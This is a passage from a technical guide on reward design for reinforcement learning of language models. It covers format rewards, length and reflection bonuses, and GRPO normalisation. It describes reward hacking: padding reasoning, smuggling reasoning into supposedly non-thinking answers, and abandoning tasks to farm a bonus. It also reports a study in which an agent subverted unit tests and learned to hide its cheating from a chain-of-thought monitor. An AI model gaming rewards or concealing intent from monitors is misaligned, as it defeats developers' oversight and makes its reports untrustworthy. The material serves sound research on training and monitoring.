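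He et al. dropped the format reward. Training still encouraged valid actions, because an invalid one ended the attempt and forfeited the accuracy reward. The resulting model scored 56.1% on the Video-Holmes benchmark, compared with 27.8% for the general model it was built on. Most of that gain may come from the fine-tuning and the use of actions, so the gain doesn't measure how much the format reward had reduced accuracy.

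### When a broken format already fails the task

*InftyThink+* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) generalises this argument. Its model reasons in rounds and writes a summary at the end of each one. The next round sees only the problem and that summary, which a program has to extract to build the next prompt. If the format is broken, the program finds no summary, the attempt ends without an answer, and the reward is 0. The paper therefore argues that a format reward is largely redundant and warns that it could steer training toward matching the template at the expense of better reasoning.

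This is an argument, not a direct comparison of the two options. It is at least compatible with their results, in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model rewarded only for correct answers went from 29.5% to 50.9% on AIME 2024.

The argument works only if the model produces valid responses often enough. Suppose it solves 30% of the problems on which it follows the format. If it follows the format 90% of the time, 27% of rollouts succeed, and 92% of groups of eight contain both successes and failures. If it follows the format 10% of the time, 3% of rollouts succeed, and 22% of groups are mixed. The correctness reward still favours the right format in the second case, but most groups produce no update.

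Yan and colleagues avoided this problem by first fine-tuning the model on reasoning examples converted to the new format. However, when Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-Small-24B on about 15,000 short solutions before reinforcement learning, they raised its initial accuracy but lowered the accuracy it eventually reached. Fine-tuning for 500 steps did more harm than fine-tuning for 100. The examples probably taught the model to reason briefly as well as to follow instructions. Fine-tuning meant only to teach a format should be short, and its examples should contain the kind of reasoning the designer wants to keep.

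### Rules that are too loose

The best evidence for checking format strictly comes from *Ring-Zero*, in which Tang and colleagues compared two format rules on a 104-billion-parameter model. The looser rule required only that the reasoning appear between thinking tags. The stricter one also required the answer to appear between answer tags and the response to stop immediately afterwards.

With the looser rule, responses grew rapidly while the reward stayed flat. The researchers read the responses and found that the model was adding endless garbled text after its answer. The stricter rule prevented this, and they used it for all stages of training. The trillion-parameter model reached 84.2% on AIME 2026 after the first stage.

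The looser rule didn't penalise the garbled text or directly reward it, but another part of the training setup probably encouraged it. In the first stage, the researchers summed the updates for all tokens without dividing by response length, so a long successful response had a larger effect than a short one. Extra text after a right answer could therefore become more common.

Both runs had a format reward, so we can learn more from comparing them about what a format check should cover than about whether to reward format. The most useful part of the stricter rule was probably the check on where the response ended. Tang and colleagues write that only responses that stopped properly received any credit. Their formula adds separate rewards for accuracy and format, so this can be true only if the verifier also rejected answers in responses that didn't stop properly.

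A format check can also protect a step that the final answer doesn't reveal. *Think Twice* (2025) describes a reward model that judges responses in two turns, first by picking out what to examine and then by reconsidering it. If training scored only the final verdict, a judge that skipped the second turn and happened to be right would earn full reward. The researchers therefore used

reward = format + w × outcome

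where format is 0 for a well-formed judgement and a negative number λ for a malformed one. The outcome is 0 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one, and it counts only if the judgement is well-formed.

λ has to be below −w, or a judge that is unsure of the verdict does better by breaking the format. With w = 1 and λ = −0.5, for example, a wrong verdict earns −1 and a malformed judgement only −0.5. If λ is −2 instead, the rewards for right, wrong and malformed judgements are 0, −1 and −2. These are Zeng and colleagues' rewards of 1, 0 and −1 shifted down by one point, so this scheme would probably also be risky for a model that often breaks the format.

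### Two format-only experiments with opposite results

Two experiments rewarded format alone, whether or not the answer was right. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (Xin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one of them, which trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics. With the format reward, accuracy rose as fast as with a correctness reward for the first 15 steps, then levelled off. The average on three benchmarks was 36.6% before training, 51.6% with the format reward and 53.0% with the correctness reward.

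The other experiment used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a much smaller model already trained to follow instructions. It was trained for 100 steps on 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, with a prompt that asked for the answer between tags. The experiment also included a run that rewarded only accuracy and one that weighted accuracy at 0.7 and format at 0.3. The table shows the percentages before and after training.

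| Reward | Responses in the right format | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Format only | 43.8 → 100 | 22.8 → 2.5 |
| Accuracy only | 39.0 → 6.2 | 25.8 → 33.5 |
| 0.7 × accuracy + 0.3 × format | 39.0 → 83.8 | 25.8 → 32.5 |

Each row is a single run on a small test set, so small differences mean little, but the fall from 22.8% to 2.5% is large. Most of the drop happened within 20 steps, while the format score rose to 97%.

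Several differences could explain the opposite results. One is that the 7-billion-parameter model already had the ability that the benchmarks measured, while the 0.5-billion-parameter model did not. Before training, the larger model solved 94.0% of MATH-500 problems at least once in 64 attempts, and format-only training left that figure unchanged. Its main weakness on a single attempt seems to have been how it presented its answers.

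The studies also measured accuracy differently. If a grading program can't find a model's answers, teaching the model the expected format raises its measured accuracy even when its mathematics stays the same. This probably accounts for some of Xin and colleagues' gain. They measured 50.8% on MATH-500 for the untrained model, while Zeng and colleagues measured 63.6% for the same model. The gap most likely comes from different prompts and different ways of extracting the answer. In the small experiment, the grader checked the last number in the response, whether or not the response used tags, so learning to use the tags could not raise accuracy much.

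The format checks also differed. Xin and colleagues used SymPy, a software library for algebra, to check that the mathematics was well-formed. The small experiment rewarded the tags whatever they contained, so a response could skip the working, put any number between the tags and earn full reward.

No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is uncertain. But Xin and colleagues' result shows that format can be the main obstacle for a model that already knows how to solve the problems, not that format can replace correctness as a reward. The mixed-reward run is more encouraging for designers who need a format, because it kept nearly all of the accuracy gain while more than doubling the share of responses in the right format. Its weights gave 0.7 to a right answer in the wrong format and 0.3 to a wrong answer in the right format.

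### How answer extraction changes the choice

If a format is needed only to help the verifier find the answer, the designer may be able to improve the verifier instead. The same small experiment compared three ways of extracting answers from 500 responses by the untrained model. Claude Haiku 4.5 identified the answer each response actually gave and agreed with a person on 48 of 50 examples. The table gives each method's precision and recall, in percent, and the model's accuracy after training with that method as the reward.

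| Where the program looks | Precision | Recall | Accuracy after training, most likely tokens | Accuracy after training, random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in the response | 70.3 | 96.4 | 46 | 34.3 |
| The last number | 96.2 | 91.4 | 32 | 32.5 |
| Between the answer tags | 95.7 | 31.4 | 48 | 28.2 |
| (No training) | – | – | 46 | 26.5 |

Reading answers only from the tags missed more than two thirds of the right ones, because the untrained model used the tags less than half the time. Accepting the known answer anywhere in the response found nearly all the right answers, but about 30% of the responses it accepted were wrong. Taking the last number as the answer missed few right answers and accepted few wrong ones, though it fails when a response ends with a remark such as "every 7 days".

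The most accurate extraction method did not clearly produce the best-trained model. When the trained models always chose the most likely token, the model trained using last-number extraction solved only 32% of the test problems, fewer than the untrained model. But the test had only 50 problems, so the difference is seven answers, and the ranking changed when the models sampled tokens at random. The measurements of the extraction methods are more reliable because they come from 500 responses.

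Tolerant extraction can make a model less likely to follow the required format. In the accuracy-only run, which accepted the known answer anywhere in the response, the share of responses in the right format fell from 39.0% to 6.2%. That is harmless if only the verifier needed the format, but not if an application depends on it.

### Choosing by model and task

A few hundred responses from the starting model are enough for a first decision. The designer should count how many follow the format, and how many of the others contain a right answer that a more tolerant program could find. No experiment has compared all four options on the same model, so these rules rest partly on judgement:

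- If a base model often breaks the format but a program can still find its answers, as in most mathematics, leave format out of the reward. Use a simple prompt and a tolerant extraction method.
- If the output is useless without the format, as with tool calls or summaries that the next round needs, teach the format with a short round of fine-tuning. Then let a broken format fail the task, with no separate bonus.
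- If the model already follows the format about 90% of the time or more, make it a requirement. Score a broken format the same as a wrong answer, not lower, so that long attempts don't become too risky.
- If an application needs the format and the model follows it only some of the time, add a bonus that is clearly smaller than the correctness reward. A right answer in the wrong format should always earn more than a wrong answer in the right one.
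- If the model can either answer at once or use tools first, avoid a format bonus that an immediate answer can earn more safely.

Whichever option the designer chooses, the check should cover the whole response, including where it stops.

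## Rewarding visible reasoning and its length

A format reward checks where the reasoning is placed. Some designers also reward features of the reasoning, such as numbered steps, words like "wait" and "alternatively", or length. Models that reason well often produce text with these features, because long solutions leave room for changing approach and correcting mistakes. Like a format bonus, a bonus for these features also provides a training signal when every answer is wrong.

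But a program that counts such features can't detect whether the answer depended on a step. A model can write "Step 2" in a few tokens without solving any more of the problem.

### A bonus for step markers

Pradipta, in *Shaping Reasoning Through Rewards*, a bachelor's thesis, tested a reward of this kind:

reasoning bonus = min(1, number of step markers / 3)

A step marker is a phrase such as "Step 1:", "First," or "Next". Suppose the problem asks how many pencils there are in 7 boxes of 12. This invented response earns the full bonus:

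> Step 1: Read the problem carefully. Step 2: Identify the important numbers. Step 3: Combine them to find the answer. The answer is 19.

The response "7 × 12 = 84" earns no bonus at all.

In the thesis's fullest reward, the bonus had a weight of 0.1 and correctness 0.7, so a right answer still earned more. The weights don't help when every answer in a group is wrong. Pradipta used groups of six. If six wrong rollouts differ only in that one contains three step markers, that one gets an advantage of +2.24. A lone correct answer in a group of six would get the same advantage from a plain reward of 1 or 0.

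Pradipta used GRPO to train a base model with 1.5 billion parameters on 1,000 GSM8K questions, testing three rewards with five runs each. The table gives averages over the runs.

| Reward | Accuracy on test problems (%) | Response length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and format | 48.4 | 287 |
| The same, plus terms for length and repetition | 22.8 | 412 |
| The same, plus the bonus for step markers | 29.9 | 385 |

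Under the simplest reward, 64.9% of responses contained step markers although nothing paid for them. With the bonus, nearly all did.

Pradipta concludes that simpler rewards work better, but the evidence is weak. Three of the five runs behind the 22.8% average collapsed during training. If those three ended near zero, the other two averaged about 57%, which is better than the simplest reward. The low average may therefore reflect how often training failed rather than how well the model reasoned when training succeeded. The learning rate was 100 times the one in the larger experiments described below, which may have contributed to the collapses. The weights on accuracy and format also changed between rewards, so the low average can't be attributed to any single term.

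One of the thesis's figures is also hard to reconcile with the rest. Responses with step markers were right about half the time under every reward, yet the model that used them in nearly every response was right only 29.9% of the time. The thesis still gives a clear example of a model learning to produce the markers it is rewarded for.

### Words of reflection

Counting words such as "wait" and "recheck" is no more reliable. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with PPO and a reward based only on its final answers. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 52.0% to 77.4%, but it used "wait", "recheck" and "alternatively" no more often than before. The base model already used some of these words.

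In another of their experiments, "alternatively" became more common while accuracy fell. The researchers discounted the correctness reward by 1% per token, so a token 500 places before the end received less than 1% of it, and early steps toward a solution received almost no reward. The model began abandoning approaches quickly, writing "alternatively" each time. It scored 47.9% on MATH-500, compared with 57.8% without the discount, so a bonus for reflection words would have favoured the worse model.

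### A length reward that paid for repetition

Responses can grow too long even when length isn't rewarded. Yeo and colleagues first fine-tuned two models on long solutions from a stronger model, then trained them with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. Responses grew until many filled the 16,000-token context window before reaching an answer, and accuracy fell.

To control this, the researchers made the reward depend on length. If L is the length of the response and L_max the limit, the reward is

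r_end + ½ · (r_start − r_end) · (1 + cos(πL / L_max))

The reward moves smoothly from r_start for a very short response to r_end for one close to the length limit. It falls from 2 to 1 for right answers and rises from −10 to 0 for wrong ones. A response that hits the limit gets −10.

| Share of the length limit used | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0% | +2.00 | −10.00 |
| 25% | +1.85 | −8.54 |
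| 50% | +1.50 | −5.00 |
| 75% | +1.15 | −1.46 |
| Just under 100% | +1.00 | 0.00 |
| Limit reached | −10.00 | −10.00 |

The aim was to encourage brevity when the model can solve a problem and more reasoning when it can't. A right answer always earns more than a wrong one, unless it hits the limit. But the reward also pays for text that does nothing. Suppose the model answers correctly with probability q however much it writes. Going from a very short response to one just under the limit costs 1 point when the answer is right and gains 10 points when it is wrong. Writing more therefore raises the average reward whenever

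10 · (1 − q) > q

which is true for any q below 10/11, or about 91%. On all but the easiest problems, padding pays.

The new reward stabilised length and accuracy at first, and it improved scores on other benchmarks. With enough further training, however, the model began lengthening its reasoning on hard questions by repeating itself. It also used "alternatively" less often, which suggests it was trying fewer approaches. The pressure toward longer reasoning was strongest when training accuracy was low, as expected from the arithmetic.

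Yeo and colleagues added a repetition penalty of −0.05 for each token in any 40-token sequence that matches an earlier one. This made responses shorter and raised benchmark scores. The penalty worked best when it mainly affected tokens close to the repetition. The model scored about 58% on MATH-500 with that setting, compared with 55.7% when everything written before the repetition shared the penalty equally. Ordinary GRPO couldn't concentrate the penalty this way because it uses a single advantage for the whole response. The check also catches only exact repetition, so a model can avoid the penalty by rewording each repeated passage.

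Yeo and colleagues also tried rewarding longer correct answers, with a reward that rose from 0 for the shortest to 10 for the longest. Responses became much longer, and benchmark scores fell because the model often failed to finish within the limit. Pradipta's length term was modelled on their work but also gave longer correct answers more reward, so its poor results are not a fair test of the version they recommend.

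### Penalties on length

Long reasoning is expensive to run, so many designers subtract points for length. Under GRPO, this can go wrong when the rollouts in a group are all right or all wrong. If all are right, even a tiny penalty pushes the model toward its shortest solution. If all are wrong and the penalty applies to wrong answers too, the update favours the shortest one, and the model learns to give up early on the problems that need the most work.

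*Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (Gan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how a length penalty affects accuracy in published models. The table shows average accuracy (%) and average length (tokens) on five mathematics benchmarks for two sizes of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen. The trained versions come from Efficient-Reasoning, a method with a length penalty of adjustable strength.

| Training | 1.5B accuracy | 1.5B length | 7B accuracy | 7B length |
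|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.0 | 12,736 | 53.0 | 9,833 |
| No length penalty | 38.2 | 9,456 | 53.9 | 8,604 |
| Weaker penalty | 36.5 | 8,652 | 52.2 | 7,535 |
| Stronger penalty | 33.2 | 6,039 | 51.2 | 6,910 |

Training without a penalty shortened the smaller model's responses by a quarter and made it slightly more accurate. The stronger penalty cut the smaller model's token use by another third but lowered its accuracy by 5 points. The larger model lost 2.7 points. Accuracy fell on easier problems too. Compared with no penalty, the smaller model lost 3.0 points on AIME 2024 but 8.6 on Minerva, a benchmark on which its responses had been much shorter to begin with.

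A designer can also put most of the length penalty on the steps that contribute least. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) does this by measuring each step's gain in log-probability, as described earlier for step rewards. Reasoning became 64.3% shorter on average, and accuracy was 5.7% higher than the base model's, though some of the accuracy gain may come from the correctness reward rather than the penalty. As with step rewards, a lucky guess can distort the measure.

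### Thinking that moves into the answer

Some models can either reason before they answer or skip the reasoning, which saves most of the cost on easy problems. To encourage skipping, designers pay more for right answers without reasoning. Gan and colleagues studied a reward of this kind, which they took from an earlier method called AutoThink:

| Response | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| With thinking | 1 | 0 |
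| Without thinking | 2 | −1 |

The program counts a response as "without thinking" if it begins with the marker that closes the thinking section. The model can still write that marker first and then reason at length in the part meant for the answer.

Suppose a model that thinks solves a problem with probability t. Its average reward is t if it thinks in the proper place. If it puts the same reasoning after the marker, it earns 2 with probability t and −1 otherwise, so the average is

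2t − (1 − t) = 3t − 1

This exceeds t whenever t is above 0.5. On a problem that the model solves 80% of the time, moving the reasoning raises the average reward from 0.8 to 1.4 without improving the model's accuracy or reducing the compute it uses.

The researchers trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with this reward and searched its supposedly non-thinking responses for words such as "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Double-Check". On three benchmarks, they appeared in 3.9% of these responses after 100 steps, 17.9% after 300 and 94.2% after 500. Word counts are a crude measure of reasoning, but response lengths also suggest that non-thinking responses can contain it. For a published AutoThink model from the method's first training stage, non-thinking responses to AIME 2024 problems averaged 10,845 tokens, compared with 11,976 for responses with thinking.

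A limit on the length of non-thinking responses is the obvious remedy, but one limit can't suit every problem. Thinking about an easy problem may take fewer tokens than writing out the solution to a hard one. Gan and colleagues set the limit separately for each problem:

1. Find the rollouts in the group that do think, and measure only the written solution that follows the thinking.
2. Set the limit at twice the average length of those solutions, or at 1,000 tokens if no rollout in the group used thinking.
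3. Give −2 to any non-thinking response that exceeds the limit, whether or not its answer is right.

With this rule, the telltale words appeared in 5.1% of non-thinking responses after 500 steps. In the final model, average accuracy on the five benchmarks rose from 37.0% to 41.0%, while average length fell from 12,736 tokens to 5,893. Its responses were about as short as those of the model with the stronger penalty in the previous table, and its accuracy was 7.8 points higher.

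Skipping thinking explains only part of the drop in response length. The final model skipped thinking in fewer than 2% of its responses to AIME 2024 problems, yet its average response on them was still half as long as before. So most of the reduction on hard problems must have come from shorter thinking, which this reward doesn't target directly.

### The cost to monitoring

Developers also read a model's reasoning to find out what it is doing. A response that passes every test may have solved the task or tampered with the tests, and the reasoning often shows which. Rewarding the content of the reasoning can make this evidence less reliable, because the model learns to write what scores well.

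In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI gave a reasoning model partly written code repositories and told it to make all the unit tests pass. A second model, the monitor, read its reasoning, actions and final output, and was very good at flagging attempts to subvert the tests. During training, the reasoning model found two hacks that worked in nearly every environment.

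The researchers then tried penalising the agent when its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. Under enough of this pressure, the agent learned to keep cheating without writing about it, which made it harder to monitor even though its reasoning looked better. The thinking-mode experiment is similar in that a reward based on what appears in one part of a response can change that part without changing the underlying behaviour.

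Developers can also grade reasoning by accident. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally exposed the reasoning of several released models to the model graders that score responses during reinforcement learning. It found no clear drop in how well an overseer can detect misbehaviour from the reasoning (monitorability), but it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Its policy is still to avoid grading reasoning during reinforcement learning.

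*A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, assesses OpenAI's evidence on the effects of accidentally grading models' written reasoning (chain of thought, or CoT). OpenAI's two main arguments were that seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and that the models' scores on a test of monitorability stayed fairly constant through the affected training. The reviewer judged that OpenAI's investigation removed about 80% of the added concern that the disclosure would otherwise have caused.

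The remaining worry is that training suppressed rare but important statements. In the review's hypothetical example, a model mentions a harmful goal in 0.1% of the affected responses, and the grader marks down only those responses. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the responses in training GPT-5.4 Thinking, so about 15 responses in a million would be marked down for this reason. (The review's figure is ten times higher because of a multiplication error.) Neither of OpenAI's measurements would detect so small an effect, but the training run may have been large enough for the model to learn to leave such statements out. The reviewer put the probability that training had suppressed them at perhaps 3%.

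OpenAI also deliberately graded reasoning in experiments, most of which affected more samples than the accidental grading had. The reasoning didn't change substantially in the ways the researchers measured, such as how confident it sounded. Redwood Research accepts this finding but points out that other properties may change at different speeds.

Anthropic also accidentally exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function through a technical error, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. The error affected three models and went unnoticed for a long time.

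### The case for some pressure on the reasoning

Rewarding only correct answers doesn't keep reasoning readable, and a monitor can't use reasoning it can't read. DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed languages within a single response. Some of the reasoning OpenAI published from its coding agent is hard to follow because it leaves out common words such as "the" and "is". A length penalty could encourage more of this shorthand. Without any pressure toward ordinary language, reasoning might drift until people can no longer interpret it.

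DeepSeek addressed language mixing when training DeepSeek-R1 by adding a reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language. This reward made the reasoning more readable but slightly reduced performance, a tradeoff DeepSeek accepted. Yeo and colleagues' repetition penalty also acts on the reasoning text, and it improved both accuracy and length.

Unlike Baker and colleagues' penalty, a reward from a program that measures language or repetition is the same whether the reasoning describes an honest solution or a plan to cheat, so it gives the model no direct reason to conceal the plan. A model grader that scores reasoning for being sensible or well-intentioned does give the model such a reason. This distinction is persuasive, but none of these experiments measured whether monitoring still works under a readability reward. A short round of fine-tuning on readable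 examples can also influence style. It may be gentler than continued pressure from a reward, though it can teach the model to write reasoning that merely looks tidy.

For most tasks, the safest design is to remove the reasoning before passing a response to any grader that judges content. A separate program can check the tags, the language and repetition. The training software should also scan for responses that reached a grader with their reasoning attached, since OpenAI found its own errors with a similar system. Redwood Research notes that rewards on the final output can still change the reasoning, and that models fine-tuned on the outputs of earlier models may inherit their habits. Developers therefore can't assume that reasoning is a faithful record just because no grader saw it.

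## How small a bonus has to be

Designers usually make a bonus smaller than the correctness reward and assume that correctness will then come first. Three tests can check this assumption. An ordering test compares the rewards of single responses, an exchange-rate test compares average rewards, and a normalisation test examines the advantages that GRPO computes from the rewards. A bonus of 0.01 can pass the first two tests and still determine the direction of most updates.

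### Ordering: right answers above wrong ones

To pass the ordering test, every right answer must earn more than every wrong one. This holds if

largest total bonus − smallest total bonus < smallest gap in the correctness reward

Penalties count as negative bonuses. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The designer adds up to 0.2 for format and 0.1 for using a tool, and subtracts up to 0.3 for length. The total bonus then runs from −0.3 to +0.3, a range of 0.6, which is smaller than the gap of 1 between right and wrong. The lowest-scoring right answer earns 0.7 and the highest-scoring wrong one earns 0.3, so every right answer still outscores every wrong one. DeepSeek's equal weights for accuracy and format narrowly fail this test, because the range and the gap are both 1.

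Bonuses have to be much smaller when the correctness reward gives partial credit. If that reward is the share of ten tests passed, neighbouring scores differ by 0.1. A format bonus of 0.2 would then rank a well-formatted program that passes seven tests above an unformatted one that passes eight. With 100 tests, the bonuses have to total less than 0.01.

### The exchange rate between bonus and accuracy

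The ordering test compares finished responses, but training changes how often the model produces each kind. Let p be the share of rollouts that are correct, q the share that earn the bonus, and b the size of the bonus. The average reward is

p + b · q

A change in behaviour that raises the bonus rate by Δq and lowers accuracy by Δp raises the average reward whenever b · Δq is greater than Δp.

With a format bonus of b = 0.1, a model that solves 60% of its problems and follows the format 20% of the time has an average reward of 0.62. A more rigid style of answering that follows the format every time but solves only 55% averages 0.65. The rigid style therefore scores higher on average, even though every right answer still scores higher than every wrong one. If the bonus rate can rise from 0% to 100%, a bonus of 0.1 can offset a loss of up to ten percentage points of accuracy.

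This is the largest loss of accuracy that the bonus can offset, and the actual loss may be smaller. In the small experiment that weighted accuracy at 0.7 and format at 0.3, the improvement in format added as much reward as 19 points of accuracy would have. Accuracy fell by only about one point, presumably because writing the tags didn't interfere much with the arithmetic. The relative weights matter most when the easiest way to earn the bonus is to do less work on the problem.

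A designer can also use the inequality to choose b. If the starting model earns the bonus 20% of the time, that rate can rise by at most 80 percentage points. A designer who will accept a loss of one percentage point of accuracy should therefore set b no higher than 0.01 / 0.8, or 0.0125.

A bonus that is small enough on average over the training set can still be too large on hard problems. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, giving up lowers its success rate by only five percentage points. With a bonus of 0.1, giving up then increases the expected reward if it raises the bonus rate by more than 50 percentage points.

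### Why the size cancels in a unanimous group

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, which changes how much the bonus counts from one group to the next. The exchange rate alone therefore can't determine how small the bonus has to be, as it could if training simply followed the average reward.

Consider a group of eight rollouts in which all the answers are wrong and four are well formatted. With a format bonus of b = 0.1, four rollouts get a reward of 0.1 and four get 0, so the mean and standard deviation are both 0.05. The well-formatted rollouts get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1. With b = 1, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, and the advantages are the same.

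In another group, two rollouts are correct and well formatted, and three of the six wrong ones are also well formatted. With b = 0.1, the rewards are two 1.1s, three 0.1s and three 0s, with a mean of 0.3125 and a standard deviation of 0.457. The table gives the advantages for both groups.

| Group | Response | No bonus | b = 0.1 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All wrong | Wrong, formatted | 0 | +1.00 | +1.00 |
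| All wrong | Wrong, unformatted | 0 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Two right | Right, formatted | +1.73 | +1.72 | +1.44 |
| Two right | Wrong, formatted | −0.58 | −0.47 | +0.16 |
| Two right | Wrong, unformatted | −0.58 | −0.68 | −1.12 |

In the mixed group, a small bonus works as intended, separating the wrong answers by 0.22 and barely affecting the right ones. In the all-wrong group, it separates the answers by 2.00, nine times as much. The same happens when every answer is right, but then the bonus only favors some correct answers over others, which may be what the designer wants.

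In *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, Gwak and Ritter (2026) derive this effect for a reward that easily passes the ordering test. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 30 competition problems without an answer key, treating the most common answer in each group as correct. A response that agreed with the majority earned 1, adjusted by at most 0.05 according to a pattern in the model's token probabilities. A response that disagreed earned −1, far below the minimum of 0.95 for one that agreed.

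Their derivation takes only a few lines. In a unanimous group, every rollout has the same correctness reward C, so rollout i earns C + b · f_i, where f_i measures the rewarded feature. Subtracting the mean removes C. If s is the standard deviation of the feature and ε is the tiny constant in GRPO's denominator, the advantage is

A_i = b · (f_i − mean of f) / (b · s + ε) = (f_i − mean of f) / (s + ε/b)

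The bonus size b affects these advantages only through the term ε/b. The usual ε is about a millionth, so in the all-wrong group above, where s is 0.5, b would have to fall to two millionths to halve the advantages. If a response can earn several bonuses, their relative sizes still matter, but shrinking them all together has almost no effect. Gwak and Ritter also show that b doesn't cancel in mixed groups, and they note that the final update depends on gradients and clipping as well as on advantages.

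A bonus creates updates in groups that would otherwise contribute none, which makes gains from the feature it rewards hard to interpret. In Gwak and Ritter's main comparison, average accuracy on four benchmarks was 25.5% without the bonus, 27.6% with it, and 26.0% when random scores replaced the feature. The intervals for the bonus's lead over each alternative include zero, so the feature itself may have contributed little.

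### When the average reward and GRPO disagree

On hard problems, the cancellation can reverse the direction of training. Suppose the model has two ways of responding to a problem:

- a serious attempt, which succeeds 5% of the time and never earns the bonus
- a neatly formatted guess, which never succeeds and always earns a bonus of 0.01

A serious attempt earns an average reward of 0.05 and a guess earns 0.01, so the serious attempt easily passes the exchange-rate test. But in groups of eight with four rollouts of each kind, all the serious attempts fail 81% of the time. Each then has an advantage of −1, while each guess has +1. In most of the other groups, one serious attempt succeeds, and the four serious attempts average +0.36 while the guesses get −0.36. Over all groups, the average advantage is −0.74 for a serious attempt and +0.74 for a guess, so training moves the model toward guessing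 even though a guess earns a fifth as much reward.

The rare successes do produce large advantages, but GRPO's rescaling keeps them from outweighing the many groups in which only the bonus varies.

### A bonus worth one hundredth of a success

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, tested the cancellation in full training runs on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation in which a model carries out household tasks in up to 50 steps. Completing a task earned 10 points. At each step the model also predicted a few features of what it would see next, such as its location, and earned a bonus of λ times the change in its prediction accuracy since the previous step. These bonuses add up to at most λ over an episode, so with λ = 0.1 they were worth at most one hundredth of a success.

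The table shows the share of tasks that Qwen3-4B solved in the last evaluations of each run.

| Training | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Standard GRPO, no bonus | 49.5 |
| Standard GRPO with the bonus | 1.0 |
| With the bonus, discarding groups in which every rollout failed | 39.6 |
| With the bonus, without dividing by the standard deviation | 51.6 |
| No bonus, without dividing by the standard deviation | 52.6 |

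With standard GRPO, the model learned to predict its next observation perfectly by settling into situations where nothing surprising happened. It used all 50 steps and completed no tasks. Reducing λ to 0.03 and 0.01 did not help. Both runs ended with 0% or 1% of tasks completed, and the largest advantages stayed between 7 and 9 in all three runs, with no trend. These advantages exceed the ±1 in the earlier example because the software standardises each step's reward against every step in the group, up to 200 values. Models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters also collapsed.

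Once a model had collapsed, removing the division by the standard deviation didn't help. One such run scored 0% on all 11 later evaluations. Phasing out the bonus worked only if the phase-out ended early, while the model was still improving. The run that did this reached 40.1%.

Most of these results come from one seed each, and Wang used a quarter of the usual training budget. But the gap between 1% and 50% is far too large to be evaluation noise, and changing only the normalisation closed it. That is strong evidence for the mechanism in this setting.

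The prediction bonus did harm partly because GRPO amplified it and partly because a model could raise it by avoiding the task. Every run also had a 0.1 penalty for invalid actions, which GRPO amplified in the same way, yet the runs without the prediction bonus trained normally. When Wang replaced the bonus with random numbers of similar spread, which the model couldn't influence, success fell to 23.4% but not to zero.

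This can also happen when the correctness rewards in a group are only nearly equal. Wang found similar failures in WebShop, a simulated online store that scores each purchase from 0 to 1. If all the purchases in a group score about the same, a small bonus can account for most of the variation in reward. Partial credit therefore doesn't necessarily protect a run from amplified bonuses.

### A bonus that every rollout earns

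Subtracting the group's mean also limits the harm that an easy bonus can do. If all eight rollouts in a group use the required tags, the bonus raises each reward and the mean by the same amount, so the advantages don't change. When 90% of rollouts earn a bonus, all eight earn it in 43% of groups, and when 99% earn it, all eight do in 92% of groups. The bonus is then *saturated* and has almost no further influence.

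This is probably why large format rewards often do less damage than the ordering test suggests. A model that learns the tags in the first few dozen steps spends the rest of the run learning from correctness. In one of Wang's runs, the bonus depended on the model's reports of confidence, which soon were always positive. The model solved 49.5% of tasks, the same as without a bonus.

But saturation doesn't restore accuracy the model has already lost, and the small model trained on format alone lost most of its accuracy while it was still learning the tags. A saturated bonus also heavily penalizes the rare rollout that omits the tags. If one rollout in an all-wrong group of eight omits them, its advantage is −2.65 whatever the size of the bonus, and that rollout may have been trying a new approach.

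Some bonuses never saturate. Two long responses rarely have the same number of tokens, so a penalty proportional to length keeps giving rollouts different rewards until the end of training. Wang's bonus for changes in prediction accuracy also kept varying from step to step until the model had stopped doing the task. A threshold can make a continuous bonus saturate. For example, a length penalty that starts at 8,000 tokens has no effect on a group whose responses are all shorter than that.

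When two bonuses serve the purpose equally well, the better choice is the one the model can satisfy completely and early, without changing how it solves the problem.

### Dropping the division by the standard deviation

The most direct remedy is to subtract the group's mean without dividing by its standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does. With b = 0.1, the advantages in the all-wrong group become +0.05 and −0.05, and those in the mixed group become +0.79 for the right answers, −0.21 for the formatted wrong ones and −0.31 for the rest. The bonus now separates formatted from unformatted answers by 0.1 in both groups, so the exchange-rate test is reliable again. In the example of attempts and guesses, a serious attempt averages +0.02 and a guess −0.02, so training moves toward the attempts.

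*SAPD* (2026), a method for training agents from recorded experience, omits the division for this reason. Its derivation shows that the division discards the scale of the differences between rewards, but does not show that losing this scale is harmful in every case.

When correctness is the only reward, dividing by the standard deviation does little harm. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that GRPO then maximises an increasing function of the success probability p, close to (2/π) · arcsin √p for large groups. The distortion is also limited. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) points out that a mixed group of up to 16 rollouts with rewards of 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of at least 0.24. The maximum is 0.5, so the division multiplies the advantages in every mixed group by between 2 and about 4. A bonus removes the lower limit on the standard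 deviation, because it can give a group whose answers are all right or all wrong a standard deviation of 0.05 or 0.0005.

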